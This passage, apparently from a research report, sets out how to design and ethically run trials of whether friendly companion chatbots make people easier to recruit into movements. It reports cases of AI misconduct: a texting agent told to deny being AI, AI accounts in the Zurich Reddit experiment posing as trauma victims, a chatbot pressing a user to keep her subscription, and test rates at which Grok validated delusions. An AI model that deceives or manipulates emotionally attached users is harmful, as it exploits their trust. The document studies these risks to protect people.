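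Encouraging one group to see friends tests social encapsulation without isolating anyone. If isolation makes recruitment easier, fewer people should join in this group than in the ordinary relational group. People in the ordinary relational group may drift away from others without being prompted to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot, people were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions and almost as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

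But this is a weak test. Someone who spends 100 minutes a week with the chatbot and ten hours with other people has an encapsulation index of 14%, and two more hours with friends would lower it only to 12%. Friends also have little reason to object to a volunteer project. So even if both relational groups join at the same rate, isolation could still affect recruitment into a more alarming movement.

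### Contact time and length

All groups should spend the same amount of time with the chatbot, for instance 20 minutes a day, five days a week. Repeated contact can make people feel closer even to a chatbot that knows nothing about them. If the relational group also talked for longer, the evaluator couldn't separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of familiarity.

Because the trial fixes the amount of contact, it estimates the effect of a relational style only at that amount, which could be smaller than the effect of a companion in ordinary use. People would probably spend more time with a relational chatbot if nobody limited them, and the extra time may be part of how it gains influence. A fourth group with the relational version and no time limit would measure the whole effect, but it would require more participants and expose them to more risk.

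The evaluator also has to check that people spend the required time with the model. Guingrich and Graziano asked for time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each day's session and paid a weekly bonus of $5, $7 or $10 for five, six or seven days of use. Their participants averaged 6.6 days a week. A research app could log the time automatically. The number of messages is worth recording too, because a person can leave the app open without using it.

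Making the request after twelve weeks is a compromise. A request in the first two weeks would partly measure the novelty of a warm chatbot, much of which wore off within four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Waiting a year would better approximate an established friendship, but few volunteers would remain.

### The invitation

The cause has to be real and harmless, and joining it should take more effort than signing a petition. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, one conversation with a chatbot that combined several persuasion strategies made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. Since a chatbot can do this without a prior relationship, researchers would learn little about what a relationship adds by measuring signatures.

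A volunteer science project would suit better, such as one where people identify animals in photographs from remote cameras. The evaluator could count someone as having joined if they register and complete an hour of work within two weeks. The project's records would show this, so the result wouldn't depend on self-reports.

In week 12 the software inserts the same written invitation into every conversation. It explains who runs the project, that the researchers asked the chatbot to pass the invitation on, and that refusing affects neither payment nor access to the chatbot. Afterwards the chatbot can use a fact sheet to answer questions, but it doesn't return to the subject unless the person does. Without this rule, the relational version might press people harder, and the trial couldn't separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of the extra pressure.

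A harmless target limits what the trial can show. The project involves no doctrine, few demands and no concealment. If the relational group joins more often, the trial would show that a chatbot's friendship can make people more willing to act on an open request, but not whether it could also lead them to accept a strange belief or give up their savings.

The conversations should continue for two weeks after the invitation, because participants in the relational group would be saying goodbye to the model if the invitation came in the last week. The extra two weeks also let the evaluator see how each version of the model treats people who said no.

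If everyone is invited only once, in week 12, the trial can't show how the effect develops. Inviting the same people earlier as well could change how they respond in week 12, so the evaluator would have to randomly assign some people to receive their only invitation in week 2. Testing whether the difference between the relational and task-focused groups is larger in week 12 than in week 2 would require about four times as many people as testing for an equally large difference between the groups in a single week.

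### Follow-up and pre-registration

Researchers can check the project's records three months after the chatbot is removed to see who is still volunteering. Continued use of the chatbot would be a poor substitute for this measure. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the follow-up to Guingrich and Graziano's trial found that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika.

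The evaluator should run the follow-up whatever the first result is. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the main one but cancelled it because the effect of their hidden campaign was so small, so nobody knows how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted. In a recruitment trial, a small early difference might also grow once volunteers get to know each other.

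Pre-registration means publishing the plan before seeing the results, so that researchers can't choose whichever analysis looks best. The plan should define joining, name the main comparison, and specify how to treat people who leave and what to do if the model changes. Long studies seldom go entirely to plan. Velez and colleagues list six departures from theirs, including new features they added for every group midway through to create openings for the campaign. They also ran one check about 11 hours after the final survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. The check used only conversation logs and probably did no harm, but readers can judge this only because the plan and the departures are public.

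### How many people the trial needs

Suppose that 10% of the task-focused group would join, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 15%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two joining rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 15% and 10%:

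n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

This assumes that everyone stays. If 30% of each group leave before week 12 and never see the invitation, they count as not joining. The rates fall to 10.5% and 7%, and the difference between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.5:

n = 7.84 × (0.0940 + 0.0651) / 0.001225 ≈ 1,020

Recruiting just enough people for 680 to remain after a 30% loss would give about 975, which is slightly too few. The loss could well be higher than 30%, since only 58% of the people who enrolled in Velez and colleagues' study answered the main questions at the end. If 42% were lost after assignment, the study would need about 1,250 people per group.

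With 1,020 people in each of three groups, the study needs 3,060 people. If the evaluator treats the comparison between the two relational groups as equally important, there are two chances of a false positive. Halving the permitted risk for each comparison raises the requirement to about 1,230 people per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10% to 12%, would take about 3,840 people per group even if nobody dropped out.

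Such a trial doesn't exist yet because it would need so many people and cost so much. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group because 0.30 standard deviations was the smallest effect they considered worth finding. A trial of that size would detect the difference between 15% and 10% only about 55% of the time, even without dropout. At the $20 an hour they paid, 14 weeks of conversation would cost about $470 a person, or $1.4 million for 3,060 people if everyone stayed to the end.

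### People who leave

In a recruitment trial, analysing only the people who stayed could produce a false effect. Researchers may be inclined to exclude the others because they never received the invitation. Both Akbulut and colleagues and Guingrich and Graziano reported results only for people who finished.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 100 of whom would join regardless of which chatbot they used. The relational chatbot annoys 400 people who would never have joined, and they leave the study. Only 200 such people leave the task-focused group. Among those who stay, 100 of 600 join in the relational group (17%) and 100 of 800 join in the task-focused group (12.5%). The relational chatbot appears better at recruiting only because more uninterested people left its group. Counting everyone originally assigned to each group gives the correct rate, which is 10% in both.

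Dropout can bias the results even when each group loses the same share of people, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Velez and colleagues found that about 81% of each group answered the final survey, and that the people who answered had similar characteristics across the groups. Such comparisons cover only the characteristics that the researchers measured.

Counting people who leave the study as not joining works because the project's records cover everyone. It wouldn't work for a survey of beliefs, where the answers of people who left are missing. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again months later, they dealt with missing answers in two ways, and the AI's advantage remained under both. They reweighted the results, giving more weight to returning participants who resembled those who didn't return. They also bounded the result by recalculating it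 under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people.

### Whether the bond explains the effect

If more people in the relational group join, the evaluator will want to know whether the bond caused the difference. The usual method is mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable, here the bond, and the part that doesn't. The evaluator measures the bond in week 11, checks that the relational version strengthened it and that people with stronger bonds joined more often, and combines the two results.

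The method can suggest that a bond led people to join when it had no effect. Suppose each group has 500 sociable people, 20% of whom join, and 500 reserved people, 5% of whom join, regardless of any bond. Each group produces 125 volunteers, so the chatbot's style makes no difference. In the relational group, 400 of the sociable people and 200 of the reserved people form a bond, compared with 250 and 50 in the task-focused group. The relational version therefore doubles the share of people with a bond, from 30% to 60%. Within the relational group, 15% of the people with a bond join, compared with 8.75% of the rest, because a larger share of them are sociable. Multiplying the 30-point rise in bonds by the 6.25-point gap in joining suggests that the bond raised the share who joined by 1.9 percentage points, although its true effect was zero.

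To rule this out, the evaluator must assume that who forms a bond is effectively random among people in the same group with the same measured characteristics. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, use the term sequential ignorability for the combination of this assumption and random assignment of the treatment. The data can't confirm the assumption about bonds. Measuring sociability beforehand would help in the example, but some common causes arise only during the trial. A warm chatbot might lead Ines to confide more, and confiding might both strengthen the bond and make her more likely to say yes. Standard adjustments can't deal with a common cause that the treatment has changed. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strong a hidden common cause would have to be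 to cancel the result.

Real studies have the same problem. Guingrich and Graziano found a link between how much people wanted company and the social effects they reported. They attribute about 57% of that link to how humanlike people found Replika, but they randomly assigned neither the desire for company nor the impression of humanlikeness. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded by it, but neither warmth nor tailoring affected persuasion through trust.

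A better design also intervenes on the bond. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, show that when the treatment and the intermediate variable each have two values, randomising the treatment alone can't even reveal whether the effect through that variable is positive or negative. They suggest adding a second experiment in which researchers also set the intermediate variable or, if they can't, randomly encourage it. Here, the second experiment might give a randomly chosen half of each group a chatbot that confides something first. *Before Bringing It Up* cites a three-week study in which a chatbot's own disclosures led people to disclose more deeply and affected how intimate the exchange felt.

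This still requires the encouragement to affect joining only through the bond, but confiding might also make an invitation seem more sincere. The result would apply only to people whose bond the encouragement changed. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a product is dangerous doesn't need this analysis, since the trial already measures how much the relational version as a whole increases joining.

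### Studying relationships that already exist

A trial cannot ethically create a two-year relationship and then exploit it. Researchers can instead study relationships and changes they did not cause, but each of these designs leaves more room for alternative explanations than a trial would.

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of companion users who donate chat logs | Who raised a cause first, and what changed before what | Whether the chatbot caused the change |
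| Random encouragement to use or pause an app | The effect on people who respond to the encouragement | The effect on people too attached to pause |
| Staggered launch of a feature | The effect of that feature while some users still lack it | Effects that appear after everyone has it |
| Sudden product change | What happens when people lose a feature or character | What having it did to them in the first place |

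A panel study that follows several thousand users of companion chatbots for a year could detect rare cases of recruitment that a trial would miss. Diaries kept alongside the chat logs would show whether users lost friends before or after a movement first came up in the chats. But people who become attached to a chatbot differ from those who don't, and background questions can't cover every difference. Participants may also withhold embarrassing conversations, or talk differently if they know that researchers will read their chats. For this reason, Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their trial to ask for permission to collect the chats.

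An evaluator can turn such a panel into an experiment by encouraging a random subset to change their behavior. Suppose the evaluator offers a random half of the panel $50 to pause their companion app for a month, and 45% of them pause, compared with 5% of the others. If the half offered the money spends an average of 0.8 more hours a week with friends, dividing by the 0.40 difference in pause rates gives an effect of two hours a week for people who paused because of the offer. Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation for their hidden campaign. Assignment to the campaign raised the share of people who encountered its argument by 51 percentage points, so the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations corresponds to 0.068 among those it reached.

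The calculation assumes that the $50 offer affects people only by making them pause, but the money could also pay for a dinner with friends. The result applies only to people who were willing to pause for $50, who are probably the least attached. The design is also expensive, because when only 40% of people respond to the offer, the study needs about six times as many participants as it would if everyone did.

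Companies often release a feature to some users before others. If a companion app switches on long-term memory for a randomly chosen tenth of its users each week, an evaluator can compare early and late users in an experiment far larger than an academic trial. If it starts with paying customers or one country, the evaluator has to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and should check whether they did before the launch. Either way, the comparison ends when the last users get the feature, which may be long before anyone has joined a movement. The company's logs also cover only what happens in the app, so someone has to ask users what they did outside it.

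Studying sudden changes is the only one of these designs that shows what happens when a company disrupts many established relationships at once. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found more than 80,000 posts about endings with AI companions in five Reddit communities, and distinguished endings caused by the platform from those caused by the user or outside circumstances. Only endings caused by the platform are much use as natural experiments, because someone who deletes an app has usually changed already. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that little research covers the removal of one model from a service that continues. These removals are valuable because users lose a particular character but keep access to a capable chatbot, which helps separate the bond from the usefulness of the software.

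Users' posts from before and after a change are weak evidence, though, because the most upset users post the most. A person who abandons a cause the week after losing a companion may also be reacting to how the company handled the change. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites a study in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among the more attached. Surveying a panel on a regular schedule would help, because researchers would already have baseline measurements when an unexpected change was announced.

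### How failures appear in the data

Demand effects, in which participants do what they think the researchers want, would probably produce many registrations but little work. Using the same invitation for every group helps keep these effects similar, but they could still differ if people in the relational group feel more warmly toward the study as a whole. The evaluator can ask at the end what people thought the study was about, but those who joined may find the purpose easier to guess, so a link between guessing and joining is weak evidence. A difference between the groups in registrations but not in hours worked a month later would be better evidence of demand effects.

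If the relational version has a large effect among people who finished but none among everyone assigned, selective dropout explains the difference. Plotting departures by week helps to find the cause. Many departures from one group in the first few days suggest that people disliked that version of the chatbot, while steady losses from every group suggest boredom.

A model update produces a jump in every group on the same calendar date, which can look like a change in the relationship if everyone started on the same day. Staggering the start dates over two months lets researchers tell the two apart, because the update then reaches some people in week 3 and others in week 10. Running a downloaded model on the researchers' own computers is safer because it prevents updates altogether. Paying for a fixed version doesn't guarantee that it will remain available. According to *Empathy Is Not What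 Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that it would end API access to GPT-4o in February. A trial that began on that model in mid-December would have lost access before sending the invitation.

Using other companion chatbots before or during the trial shrinks the measured difference between groups. Someone in the task-focused group who talks to Replika every night already has a relational chatbot, and may transfer habits of trust from it to the new one. If this is happening, the groups will differ clearly among people with no other companion, and little or not at all among the rest. Akbulut and colleagues asked about outside AI use and found that their results held after they accounted for it. In a 14-week trial, the evaluator should repeat the question every month, since the trial itself may prompt people to download a companion.

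Contact between participants can also blur the difference between the groups. Two housemates might compare chatbots, or a volunteer might bring a friend who belongs to the task-focused group. Standard analyses, including those of Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Personal registration links show who came through whose invitation. Registrations that cluster within households, or that arrive before the registrant's own week 12, may be a sign of such contact. Assigning everyone in a household to the same group prevents some of this. The evaluator should record friends brought by participants as a separate outcome.

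The easiest failure to mistake for success is one where mere exposure to the chatbot produces the results. In that case, closeness scores climb for 12 weeks, people say they would miss the chatbot, and many accept its invitation, but the same happens in the task-focused group. At the end of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, compared with 28% in a separate study after a single session. The difference may reflect a growing bond, but the rate was about as high for the cold versions as for the warm ones.

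## Ethical limits and safeguards for participants

A study that reproduced Ines's story would find a grieving woman in a new city, make her depend on a chatbot, let her friendships lapse, convert her and take $200 from her. No ethics board should approve it, even though it would provide better evidence than any trial of invitations to a volunteer project. Harm in a drug trial is a side effect that researchers try to avoid, but in this study it would be the outcome being measured, so a stronger effect would mean more people harmed.

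### What the rules require

Much of modern research ethics goes back to the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979. Its first principle, respect for persons, requires that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those less able to decide get extra protection. The second, beneficence, requires researchers to limit harm and weigh it against the expected benefit. The third, justice, requires that the burdens of research not fall on whoever is easiest to recruit, which in this field would often mean lonely people.

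The US federal regulations known as the Common Rule apply these principles to research that participating federal agencies conduct or support. An institutional review board (IRB), the American term for an ethics committee, must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits. The board can waive consent only if the study couldn't practicably be done without the waiver and poses minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm is no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. "Benign behavioral interventions" can follow a lighter procedure, but they have to be brief, so months of companionship wouldn't qualify.

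In the UK, university committees review most studies of this kind. They can use the test in the British Psychological Society's code, which treats deception as inappropriate if participants are likely to be angry or upset when they learn the truth. The EU has no single law on the ethics of behavioural research, but it reviews the ethics of the projects it funds. Its data protection law, the GDPR, covers what researchers do with the conversations.

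Applied to Ines's story, these rules exclude some things entirely and allow others with safeguards.

| Part of the story | Unacceptable | Acceptable with safeguards | Substitute for the unacceptable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| She depends on the app | Trying to make people need a chatbot | A friendly chatbot with a time limit and a known end date | Studying people who already have companions |
| She sees less of her friends | Having the chatbot run down participants' friends | Encouraging a random group to see friends more | Simulated users who talk about their friends |
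| She adopts the doctrine | Promoting a belief that could cost people money, health or relationships | Promoting a harmless cause | Checking whether the model would promote the harmful belief to a simulated user |
| She pays $200 | Taking people's savings | Asking for an hour's work or part of a bonus | Interviews with people who paid real movements or scammers |
| She doesn't know who runs the app | Hiding this for months | Withholding the hypothesis, if people agree to that beforehand | Short experiments on concealment |

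The substitutes cover each part of recruitment separately. Researchers have to accept that none of them can show, in a randomised comparison, how a strong bond, isolation and a harmful doctrine work together.

### Consent and deception

Researchers can tell participants nearly everything important before a long trial starts. They can explain that the chatbot is software designed to be friendly, that some people become attached to such software, when the trial will end, and who will read the conversations. They can also say that the chatbot may pass on an invitation, without revealing that the number of acceptances is the main result.

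Consent can become less voluntary as participants grow attached to the chatbot. By week 10, a participant might stay in a study she dislikes because leaving would mean losing the chatbot. Researchers can reduce this pressure by letting people leave the research and still talk to the chatbot until the planned end date. A staff member should also phone participants every month to ask whether they want to continue. The chatbot shouldn't ask, since their attachment to it may be why they find it hard to say no.

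The week-long texting study required far more deception, because participants had to believe that both of their partners were people. Gressel and colleagues told participants beforehand that some elements of the study had to be withheld, and the participants agreed to take part on that basis. The ethics board accepted this authorised deception because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, telling people about the AI would have defeated the purpose, no method without deception was feasible, and participants would be debriefed immediately with the option to delete their data.

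The first of these grounds is the weakest because most strangers aren't following a plan adapted from scammers, though people who text strangers do risk being misled. The AI also had instructions to deny being an AI. One participant asked their texting partner whether he was using AI, believed the denial, and said after the debriefing, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A committee applying the British test would want to know how many other participants felt that way.

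The researchers also screened volunteers for severe distress and banned links, pictures and calls. Software scanned the messages for words that suggested anxiety, harassment or self-harm, and a research assistant reviewed the chats twice a day. A moderate alert would have paused both chats and led to a phone call the same day, with an offer to withdraw. A severe alert would have ended the person's participation and sent them to campus counselling. Staff rehearsed a severe case before the study began.

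No alert of this kind proved necessary, but 32 people are too few to show that the method is safe. Even if 9% of such participants would suffer serious distress, a study of 32 would have a 5% chance of seeing none. Keyword alerts are also poorly suited to detecting attachment, because someone who is growing dependent may sound happy. Gressel and colleagues chose the seven-day limit partly to prevent attachment, and it probably did more to prevent it than the alerts. A three-month version with the same alerts would lose that protection.

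### The Zurich experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran an experiment between November 2024 and March 2025 without asking anyone's consent. They used AI to post comments, 1,783 of them according to The Decoder, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A second model guessed each target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to personalize the arguments. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the second model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

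An ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice to the researchers was to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, say the researchers then switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. Responsibility is also in dispute. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher started the experiment only after leaving in September (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

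The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers disclosed it to them in March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint, asked for an apology and urged the university to prevent publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop debating on the forum if they suspect that the other side is a bot. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

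The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impractical, that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights were important. As the criticism grew, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews.

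The researchers' first argument has some merit, because people who know they are arguing with a bot may respond differently. But it is a reason to keep the secret only from ordinary users, and the researchers could have asked the moderators privately. The moderators say they would have refused, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask. Checking the comments beforehand also couldn't show how a rape survivor would feel on learning that a fellow survivor was invented.

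In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what a committee should check before it waives consent. The risk must be no higher than in daily life, no other method must be available, the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the study, and participants must hear about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She thinks the invented trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. There was also a partial alternative, since OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the same forum. That method spares the forum's users but can't show whether someone changes their mind in a live debate. Pursuit's *'We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person'* points out that the experiment lacked controls for other bots, trolls and deleted posts, so the value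 of the knowledge is doubtful too.

Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen the false identities if she had reviewed the plan. A committee reviewing a recruitment study should therefore read the chatbot's instructions and a sample of simulated conversations, and require a new application for any change in how the chatbot persuades people. Reading the instructions would also expose a false statement about consent.

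### Participants, causes and limits

A long study should exclude children, people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, and anyone who has recently left a controlling group. Excluding lonely people as well would protect them, but researchers would then learn little about the people most likely to need protection. A reasonable compromise is to begin with people at low risk and admit lonelier adults only if the first group comes to no harm. Researchers should repeat the screening every month, because Ines goes to work and functions well, and would probably pass a test for acute distress in January.

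Researchers can judge whether a cause is harmless by imagining a participant who never reads the debriefing and keeps the belief for life. Someone who continues identifying animals in photographs would lose only a few evenings. A false belief about vaccines or savings fails this test, even if the researchers intend to correct it later, because corrections don't reach everyone.

The chatbot also needs limits on its behaviour, such as a daily time cap, no messages at night, and a ban on claiming to suffer when the person is away. Researchers should test these limits on simulated users first and then keep checking real conversations, because a model can drift from its instructions over three months.

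Stopping rules should cover slow changes as well as emergencies. If a participant's time with other people falls by a third for two weeks running, a staff member could call them, and if it falls by half, staff could pause their chats. An independent panel should compare the groups every few weeks and have the power to end the trial.

These rules remove some of the people whom the chatbot influences most, but protecting them justifies the small loss of accuracy. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 people in the group with the friendly chatbot would accept the invitation, compared with 100 of 1,000 in the other group. If the rules remove 20 people from the friendly group before the invitation, half of whom would have accepted, 140 acceptances remain and the measured difference falls from 5 percentage points to 4. The researchers can report a range by counting the 20 first as refusing and then as accepting,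 which gives an acceptance rate between 14% and 16% for that group.

### When a companion disappears

Even a study that does no other harm can hurt participants badly when it ends and they lose their companion. The companion app Soulmate closed in September 2023 with a few days' notice, when it had only a few thousand active users according to Futurism. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, surveyed 60 of them, and Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed while others were deeply distraught. One man told her he felt he was losing the love of his life. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks says the users she talked to knew the chatbot wasn't a real person. Those who answered her request may have been the most upset, so the survey can't show how common such grief was.

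Users can also feel they have lost a companion while the app keeps running. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play, and companions that had been lovers began answering "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared users' posts before and after the change and found signs of mourning and worse mental health. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let existing users restore their old companions.

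Restoring a companion doesn't always help, though. *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a close analysis of about 800 posts, found that users who thought a loss was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it, for example by repeatedly feeding old conversations into a new model. Those who chose to end the relationship seemed to find closure more easily, though this may be because they were readier to leave. Some still suffered. One married man who deleted his app because it was taking over his thoughts wrote that he felt empty afterwards.

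Longer notice might soften the loss of a companion. According to the news site Sixth Tone, new rules in China against services that induce emotional dependence took effect on July 15, 2026. Alibaba's Qwen ended its companion feature that day, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app. Comparing the two groups of users could show whether the extra time helped, although the groups may also differ in other ways.

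A chatbot's farewell can influence the user. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a user held an online funeral for the chatbot companion she called her husband. In a video described by Sixth Tone, she said that she had wanted to cancel her subscription but that the chatbot had asked her to think of the new model as their child. A chatbot in a study must not use a goodbye this way.

### Ending the relationship gradually

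In the 14-week trial, participants would know the end date from the first day. During the last two weeks, sessions could fall from five a week to three and then one. The chatbot would help participants look back on their conversations and suggest people they might talk to instead. Participants could choose the day of the last conversation, so that the ending would be partly their decision. *"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes similar endings, but they are design sketches that nobody has yet tested on users.

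This gentler ending would make the chatbot's influence harder to measure. People who know that a friendship will end in April may hold back, so the trial could underestimate the influence of a companion that seems permanent. The researchers also wanted to use the last two weeks to see how the chatbot treats people who refused its invitation, and tapering would leave 4 conversations per person instead of 10. Adding two weeks to the trial would recover the lost conversations but prolong the attachment. If the chatbot encourages people to see their friends, the friends may talk them out of the cause, which would make the chatbot's influence look less durable.

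The researchers can limit the damage by measuring the bond and the response to the invitation before the taper begins, and by giving every group the same ending. They shouldn't end anyone's relationship abruptly just to study effects that are harder to detect after a gradual ending. They could compare tapers of two and four weeks instead.

Letting participants keep the chatbot after the study would postpone their grief at losing it, but would prolong their dependence when staff were no longer watching for trouble. It would also prevent researchers from learning whether the influence lasts without the relationship. A clear ending is usually better, unless a clinician thinks that stopping would be dangerous.

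A person, rather than the chatbot, should debrief participants and explain what the researchers were measuring, what they withheld and why, and which of the chatbot's behaviours came from its instructions. Participants should be able to withdraw their data and leave the volunteer project without explaining themselves to anyone there. Those who joined may be embarrassed to learn that the invitation was a test, so it helps to tell them that the project is real and their work was useful.

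A study lasting months would need to contact participants again in the weeks after the debriefing, which Gressel and colleagues don't report doing. Follow-up calls after a week, a month and three months can catch delayed grief. Banks warned that people may grieve deeply without support if others don't recognise their loss as legitimate, so the study should also pay for counselling and offer participants a way to meet each other. One Soulmate user set up a support group on Zoom after her companion urged her to turn to other users.

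### Companies experiment without review

Strict limits on researchers may leave the riskiest experiments to companies. The Common Rule generally doesn't bind a private company that experiments on its users with its own money. In 2014 Facebook faced criticism for secretly altering people's news feeds to see how their moods changed, and the journal that published the study noted that the company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Companion apps can do similar things. The legal scholar Claire Boine told Nature that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it wrote that it missed her and offered to send a selfie. Academics ran an experiment to find out which replies to a goodbye keep people talking, but a company could find out by trying several on its customers.

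The possible benefit to users doesn't justify harming volunteers in a study of dependence. There is a serious argument that a university that refuses to study dependence protects a few hundred volunteers but leaves millions of users with products that nobody independent has tested. But the volunteers would bear an additional risk, and the companies' users would be no safer unless the findings led to some change. The Zurich researchers also appealed to the importance of their subject, but they published nothing that could protect anyone. It would be better to require companies to submit risky experiments to independent review and share the results.

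That could take years, but meanwhile ethics boards can make useful research easier. Banks obtained approval for her Soulmate study within about 24 hours, so a review need not stop researchers from studying a sudden event. Boards can also look favourably on trials that reduce a risk people already face. Researchers might recruit adults who use a companion every night and randomly offer half of them a version that doesn't plead or flatter. Nobody would be more exposed than before, and the comparison could still show the effects of pleading and flattery.

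### Intimate conversations as data

The logs from a companion study would contain things participants tell almost nobody else. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, note concerns that companion apps lack robust data protection, and a study that sends its conversations through a company's servers may have the same problem. The GDPR gives special protection to data on health, sex life and political, religious or philosophical beliefs, and three months of Ines's conversations could include all of these. They would also include details about her colleagues, and about her father's illness, which her relatives never agreed to share.

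A job, a town and a date of death can together identify someone even after names are deleted. Researchers can run the model on their own computers, have software extract the measurements they need, and destroy the original text on a fixed date. Participants should be able to remove passages before anyone reads them. In the US, eligible studies can get a certificate of confidentiality, which lets researchers resist most legal demands for identifiable records.

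Protecting participants' privacy can conflict with protecting their safety, since staff can't notice a crisis in conversations that nobody reads. A workable compromise is to have software scan everything and show staff only the passages it flags, plus a small random sample of the rest to find out what it misses. The consent form has to explain this and name the situations in which staff would break confidentiality, such as when they learn of a plan to hurt someone.

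Researchers also need to take care with public posts. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". It also describes a paper that its authors retracted after it had distressed the community they studied. *"Death" of a Chatbot* removes usernames but prints users' exact words, so someone could find the original posts with a search engine. Paraphrasing would protect people better but would be somewhat less accurate.

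### Publishing without helping manipulators

Recruiters could use a successful recruitment study as a partial manual. IRBs may not prevent this, because the Common Rule tells them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. The researchers therefore have to decide for themselves what to publish, preferably with advice from people outside the project.

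Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code and full instructions, the interview transcripts and the scammers' playbook. In August 2025, they told Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the companies' models could pose as people in this way. But they published the single sentence that got the models to hide that they were AI, and described how the agent added typing errors and delays. Other researchers need such details to check the work, and the added danger may be small because the scammers already had their own playbook.

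The most dangerous result of a longer trial would probably be a ranking of tactics by how many people they recruited. Researchers could publish the overall effect, the harms and the safeguards in full, and share the exact messages only with people who have a good reason to test them. They need to decide what to withhold before circulating a draft. After the Zurich researchers withdrew public access to their preliminary findings, Retraction Watch replaced its link with a copy it had already downloaded.

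## Deciding what a result shows and what should follow

An evaluation may produce transcripts from simulated users, counts from real conversations and trial results that don't agree. Even one company's tests of one model can show improvement on one measure and decline on another. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a version of its chatbot, Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions in 2% of test scenarios, down from 8% for Grok 4.1. But when the operator's standing instructions encouraged misuse, it cooperated in 32% of scenarios, up from 20%. xAI calls this increase a side effect of the model following such instructions better. Averaging the two scores would hide both changes. These tests didn't measure recruitment, but if recruitment followed the same pattern, Grok would have become safer for a user whose ideas drift and more dangerous when a movement runs it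 in its own app.

### Combining tests, usage data and trials

Different kinds of evidence can supply different parts of one estimate:

extra recruits = users × share steered towards a cause × increase in joining among them

Usage data show the share of users whom the chatbot steers, and a trial measures the increase in joining. Scripted tests show which situations set off the steering, so the evaluator knows what to look for in the logs. These tests can also point to a change in steering before a new model has any users.

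Suppose a companion app has 10 million users and steers an estimated 0.5% of them (50,000 people) towards some group each year, based on its logs. If a trial finds that this steering raises the share who join by 2 percentage points, the estimate is 1,000 extra recruits a year. But if the logs are compatible with 0.1% to 1%, and the trial with 0 to 5 points, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 5,000.

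The true uncertainty is larger, because the people a chatbot steers in real use differ from a trial's volunteers. In a case of drift, the users brought up the idea themselves. The estimate of 2 points may be too low if these users are easier to recruit than the volunteers, or too high if many of them were about to join anyway.

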